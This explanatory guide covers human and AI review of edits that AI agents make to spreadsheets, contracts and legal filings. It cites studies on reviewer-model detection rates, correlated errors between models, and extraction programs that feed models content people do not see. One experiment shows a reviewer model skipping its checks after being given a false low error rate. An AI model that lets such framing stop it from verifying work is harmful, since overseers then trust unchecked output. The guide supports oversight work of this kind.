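Citation checks and recipes both start from something in the file. Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, argues that this limits the review of AI-written legal documents. Reviewers can check errors of commission, such as an invented case or a misquoted judgment, against the record because they appear in the text. But nothing in the text points to errors of omission, such as a missing precedent or fact, so in Williams's view reviewers can find them only by redoing the work.

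Williams mentions a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings ignore binding appellate decisions. Such a filing may cite only real cases and quote them exactly. The rent budget could fail in the same way. If the agent never opened the amendment that raised the rent to $39,000, it would cite the original lease and multiply by 4 correctly, but arrive at $144,000 instead of $156,000.

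The argument is strongest for new documents, which have no baseline to show what is missing. Even then, records of the agent's work can help reveal omissions. PaperAnchor, for example, logs each file that a recipe opens. A similar log for the budget would show that the agent opened the lease but not the amendment in the same folder.

Such a log is useful only to someone who knows what the agent should have read. A reviewer can learn this from an independent list, such as a property manager's register of leases and amendments, with much less work than redoing the whole budget. So Williams's conclusion holds for a review of the output alone, but a reviewer with other sources can find some omissions more easily. The list has to come from somewhere other than the agent, because an agent that overlooked the amendment would probably leave it off its own list too.

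## Using a second AI model as reviewer

A second AI model can read an edited file for less than a dollar and find many of its errors. It works best when it has to check each change against a source. An overall verdict such as "no problems found" is much less useful, because a model can give one without checking anything, and several models can miss the same error.

### Reviewing the edited file alone

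The simplest method is to give the model the edited file and ask what is wrong with it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested this on scientific papers. Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, then gave the papers to AI models and to two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. These are some of the results:

| System | Planted errors found, out of 100 | Comments made |
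|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

Together, the systems found 93 errors. The best score is higher than the roughly 60% of errors that people find in spreadsheets, but the material was too different for a fair comparison. Litvak had also deliberately made the test harder by replacing the first set of errors, which models found too easily, with a subtler set that included deleted passages.

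Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 found its 71 errors while making about 51 comments per paper. Some of the other comments probably pointed to real flaws in the original papers, but nobody checked. Someone who received 51 comments on a contract would have to look into each one.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a statement that the paper reported all measures and exclusions. A model given only the edited contract would have the same difficulty detecting the missing invoice condition.

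With the baseline, the model can find the deletion but may still overlook it. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when they had both versions. Newer models may do better, but a diff already lists the deletions, so it makes sense to have software compare the versions and the model explain the results.

### Asking for a single verdict

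A reviewer might instead give a model both versions and ask whether anything is wrong. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli et al., 2025) tested models on more than 7,500 altered contracts made from two public collections, CUAD and ContractNLI. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the alterations. Some made a contract contradict itself, and others made it conflict with the law. Each group had five types: vague wording, missing terms, misused terminology, broken structure and direct inconsistency.

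A Gemini model then used related clauses or legal sources to reject alterations that it rated too weak. Three language-technology researchers reviewed a quarter of the dataset and accepted 98.6% of the alterations they saw. A legal expert had confirmed that the categories were realistic, but the paper does not report that a lawyer checked individual alterations.

In the simplest task, a model answered yes or no when asked whether a document contained any discrepancy. The researchers say they supplied the original documents as well as the altered ones. On the CUAD contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for more than 90% of those with a planted discrepancy, but only about 49% of its yes answers were correct. Its overall accuracy was about 48%, which implies that it also answered yes for roughly 95% of the contracts without one, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from a yes.

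AI judges also scored the models' explanations mostly around 4 out of 5 for clarity but between 1.4 and 2.6 for completeness. The published results cover only GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, all much weaker than current models, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current model would raise a false alarm. They do show why a detection rate means little without a false alarm rate.

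A reviewer model's score can also be misleading. Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to rate, from 0 to 100, how closely a document matched its original in meaning. They report that, in a sample of 9,851 results, these ratings explained at most 25% of the variance in DELEGATE-52's own scores.

That figure applies to the harder half of the sample, in which the new document's length was within 20% of the original's. The correlation there was 0.474, and squaring it gives the share of variance explained:

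$$0.474^2 \approx 0.22 \qquad 0.634^2 \approx 0.40$$

The second calculation uses the full-sample correlation, so GPT 5.4 explained about 40% of the variance overall. The lower figure matters more for detecting silent changes, because they often leave a document's length almost unchanged. On documents whose length barely changed, simple measures of shared text did nearly as well as GPT 5.4, with correlations of about 0.4. The AI judges also tended to give high ratings to documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors.

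### Making the model check the source

A model can find more errors if it opens the source behind each figure. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) measured how much this helps. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received short briefs with nine figures on the revenue, income and profit margins of three companies. Each brief contained either no error or one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. Each lookup showed the reviewer one line of a company's financial statement, and nine lookups covered everything.

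Lijo tested the reviewer on 25 defective briefs at each of four lookup limits. It caught none of the errors when allowed no lookups, 32% when allowed one, 48% when allowed three, and 100% when allowed nine. The wrong figures were plausible, so the reviewer could not identify and correct them by reading the brief alone.

In a second test, the reviewer could choose how much to check. Its instructions priced each lookup at 3 minutes and each missed error at 10 hours, or 600 minutes. A full check therefore cost 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if the probability $q$ of an error was high enough:

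$$600q > 27 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q > 4.5\%$$

The reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. When Lijo truthfully told the reviewer that 2% of briefs contained an error, it checked nothing in three out of four cases. At 5% it checked every line in 54% of cases, and at 10% or more it always checked every line. It rarely checked only part of a brief.

This made the reviewer easy to mislead. In a third test, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but Lijo sometimes told the reviewer that the rate was 3%:

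| What the reviewer was told | Reviews with no lookups | Briefs released with a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, the true rate | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| 3% | 29 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| 3%, with an instruction to treat the figure as unverified | At least 26 of 40 | 7 of 40 |

The instruction barely helped. In 26 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing. Yet whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the error. The problem was that it checked too little, so requiring a lookup for every changed item should work better than asking the model to be sceptical. An agent's confident summary might discourage checking in the same way as the false error rate, although Lijo did not test this.

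The experiment tested one reviewing model, whose instructions stated the costs. The model that drafted the briefs made no natural errors in 140 attempts, so checking its work took time and money without correcting anything, and the experiment could not measure how well the reviewer finds such errors.

An office may therefore want to know when it can skip such a review. If 4.5% of files contained an error, the chance of finding none in 67 thoroughly checked files would be about 5%:

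$$0.955^{67} \approx 0.05$$

About 67 clean files of the same kind would be reasonable evidence that the true rate is lower. The acceptable rate depends on how much a missed error would cost, so a high-value contract could require many more clean files. The calculation also assumes that whoever checked the files would have found any errors in them.

### Why models miss the same errors

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests, because models trained on similar data often make similar mistakes. Researchers can estimate how many independent reviewers a group is worth from the average correlation between its members' errors. A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors reveal nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always err together. For $n$ models with an average correlation of $r$, the equivalent number of independent models is:

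$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven model families, most of them older than those in use now. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models on choosing the better of two answers:

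| Group | Average correlation | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those six and five weaker open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on average, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between leading models from different developers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between the three Gemini models, so mixing developers did not solve the problem.

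Adding weaker models made the group more independent but did not always make it more accurate. On the questions used for the table, a majority vote of all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The larger group did better on a second set of questions.

Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas a unanimous answer from nine equally accurate models with independent errors would almost never be wrong. Ambiguous questions may explain some of this gap, since Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, and those people often disagreed. Neither study tested document review, so the exact figures may not carry over.

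In Litvak's results, pooling the systems raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93. This is compatible with these studies, because Litvak counted an error as found if any system reported it, while Kohli and Hossain and colleagues counted votes. In a vote, a model that reports a missing condition can be outvoted by two that don't. Someone using several models to review a contract should therefore check even the problems that only one model reports, although this also means checking every model's false alarms.

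Together, the eleven systems in Litvak's results still missed seven of the 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have found all 100, so they must have tended to miss the same ones. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so a different model is a better second reviewer than another run of the first.

The reviewing model should also start in a fresh session, without the editing agent's reasoning. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) used fresh agents to review other agents' work. They warn that a fresh agent can share the first agent's blind spots, and that using another developer's model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

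### When the model reads something different from the screen

A person and an AI model can open the same office file and receive different content. Many AI systems receive text that another program has extracted from the file, rather than the page as Excel or Word displays it. The extraction program may ignore display settings or skip parts of the document.

Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested ten widely used extraction programs. In one test, a cell contained 1,000,000 but was formatted so that Excel displayed $1,000. Six of the seven programs that read spreadsheets returned 1,000,000. Either number can be right, depending on whether the column heading says "in thousands". But a person and a model discussing "the total" may not realise they are looking at different figures.

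Li also counted how often such features occur in real files. About 7% of 917 spreadsheets had a number format that materially changed a displayed value. Of 1,000 Word documents, 56% had footers, 13% had footnotes and 12% had text boxes, all of which some programs leave out. Hidden text appeared in 7% of the documents, and a program may pass it to the model even though the reader never sees it. All of these features can lead to misunderstandings, but Li's counts don't measure how often they do.

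A reviewer can take three precautions:

- Give the model a PDF of the displayed pages along with the original file. Li found that systems which also inspected the rendered page or the file's underlying parts often read it correctly.
- Ask the model to report each important figure as stored and as displayed, with its cell address and unit, then compare the displayed figure with the screen.
- Test the system on a harmless copy. Put a different marker word in the header, the footer, a footnote, a text box and some hidden text, and ask the model to list all the markers it can find. A person then has to check any part whose marker is missing from the list.

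Li similarly used marked text to test the extraction programs. An office should repeat the test after a product update, because a developer can change how its product reads files without telling users.

### What people gain from a model's advice

Despite these weaknesses, a model's advice can improve a person's review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 66 law students. In a default judgment, the person who sued wins because the other side did not respond. The students reviewed debt cases that averaged about 55 pages and decided whether each met seven legal requirements. Some had an AI assistant that recommended an answer for each requirement and quoted evidence from the case file.

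Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate than those without it and took 25.9% less time per requirement. They sometimes followed wrong advice on questions that unassisted students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost to its errors.

The assistant's design probably helped. Before the assistant made a recommendation, software checked that each quotation or table appeared in the case file and discarded any that did not. Students could then open the page and read the evidence themselves. The largest gains came on requirements that involved searching many pages for a specific fact. The assistant reduced errors by 62% on the requirement to prove the balance of the debt. Worledge and colleagues suggest that such tools work best where checking an answer is quicker than finding it.

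The requirement that the amount requested in the judgment not exceed the amount in the original complaint resembles a comparison of two versions. Students with the assistant identified 94% of the cases that broke this rule, compared with 61% for students without it. Only 18 cases broke the rule, and students with the assistant also wrongly rejected slightly more of the valid cases, so overall accuracy on this requirement barely changed.

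The size of the benefit could be different in a real office. The students were new to this work and had up to ten minutes per case, while court staff average about four, and the assistant ran on GPT-4.1, which is much older than current models. The result still suggests that people won't simply approve whatever a model recommends, at least when they can see the evidence.

### A practical division of work

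The studies above tested parts of the following procedure, not the whole of it:

1. Software compares the edited file with the baseline and produces the diff.
2. The reviewing model receives the baseline, the edited file, the request and the diff. It does not receive the agent's summary or any claim about how reliable the agent is.
3. For each item in the diff, the model looks up the relevant cells, clauses or source documents. It then explains whether the request covers the change, what effect the change has and where a person can find the evidence.
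4. Software confirms that every item has an explanation and a recorded lookup, and that each quotation appears in the file the model cites.
5. A person opens the evidence and decides whether to accept the change.

In the sales example, where the user asked only for January's sales to rise to 120, the model's report might look like this:

| Change | Model's explanation | Evidence for the person to check |
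|---|---|---|
| B2 changed from 100 to 120 | Requested | The request, and the January sales record |
| C7 changed from a formula to 20 | Not requested; June's tax no longer depends on sales or the tax rate | In a copy, change the rate in F1; C7 stays at 20 |
| C9 now refers to B8 instead of B9 | Not requested; August's tax depends on July's sales | In a copy, change B8; C9 changes too |
| C14 now stops at C12 | Not requested; the total leaves out December | Add up C2 to C13; the result is 244, but C14 shows 224 |

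The person can confirm each explanation in under a minute without trusting the model. For the contract that lost the word "undisputed", the model would likewise quote the payment clause from both versions and explain the effect of the deletion, and a lawyer could check the explanation against the two quotes.

The reviewing model should report problems without editing the file. Any repair would be another edit that needs checking, and even the best model in *SpreadsheetBench 2* fully restored only 12 of 100 damaged workbooks.

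The model can also search the edited file for passages that the agent should have changed but didn't. The person still needs their own list of expected changes, since the systems in Litvak's test had the most trouble with omissions.

When the diff is long, the person should open the evidence for every change that falls outside the edit scope or affects an important result. For the rest, the office can adapt a safeguard that Gusev and Bernal Neira propose for research, in which experts check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers have accepted, and do so again whenever the models change. If the office records the results over many files, it will learn how often its reviewing model approves a bad change.
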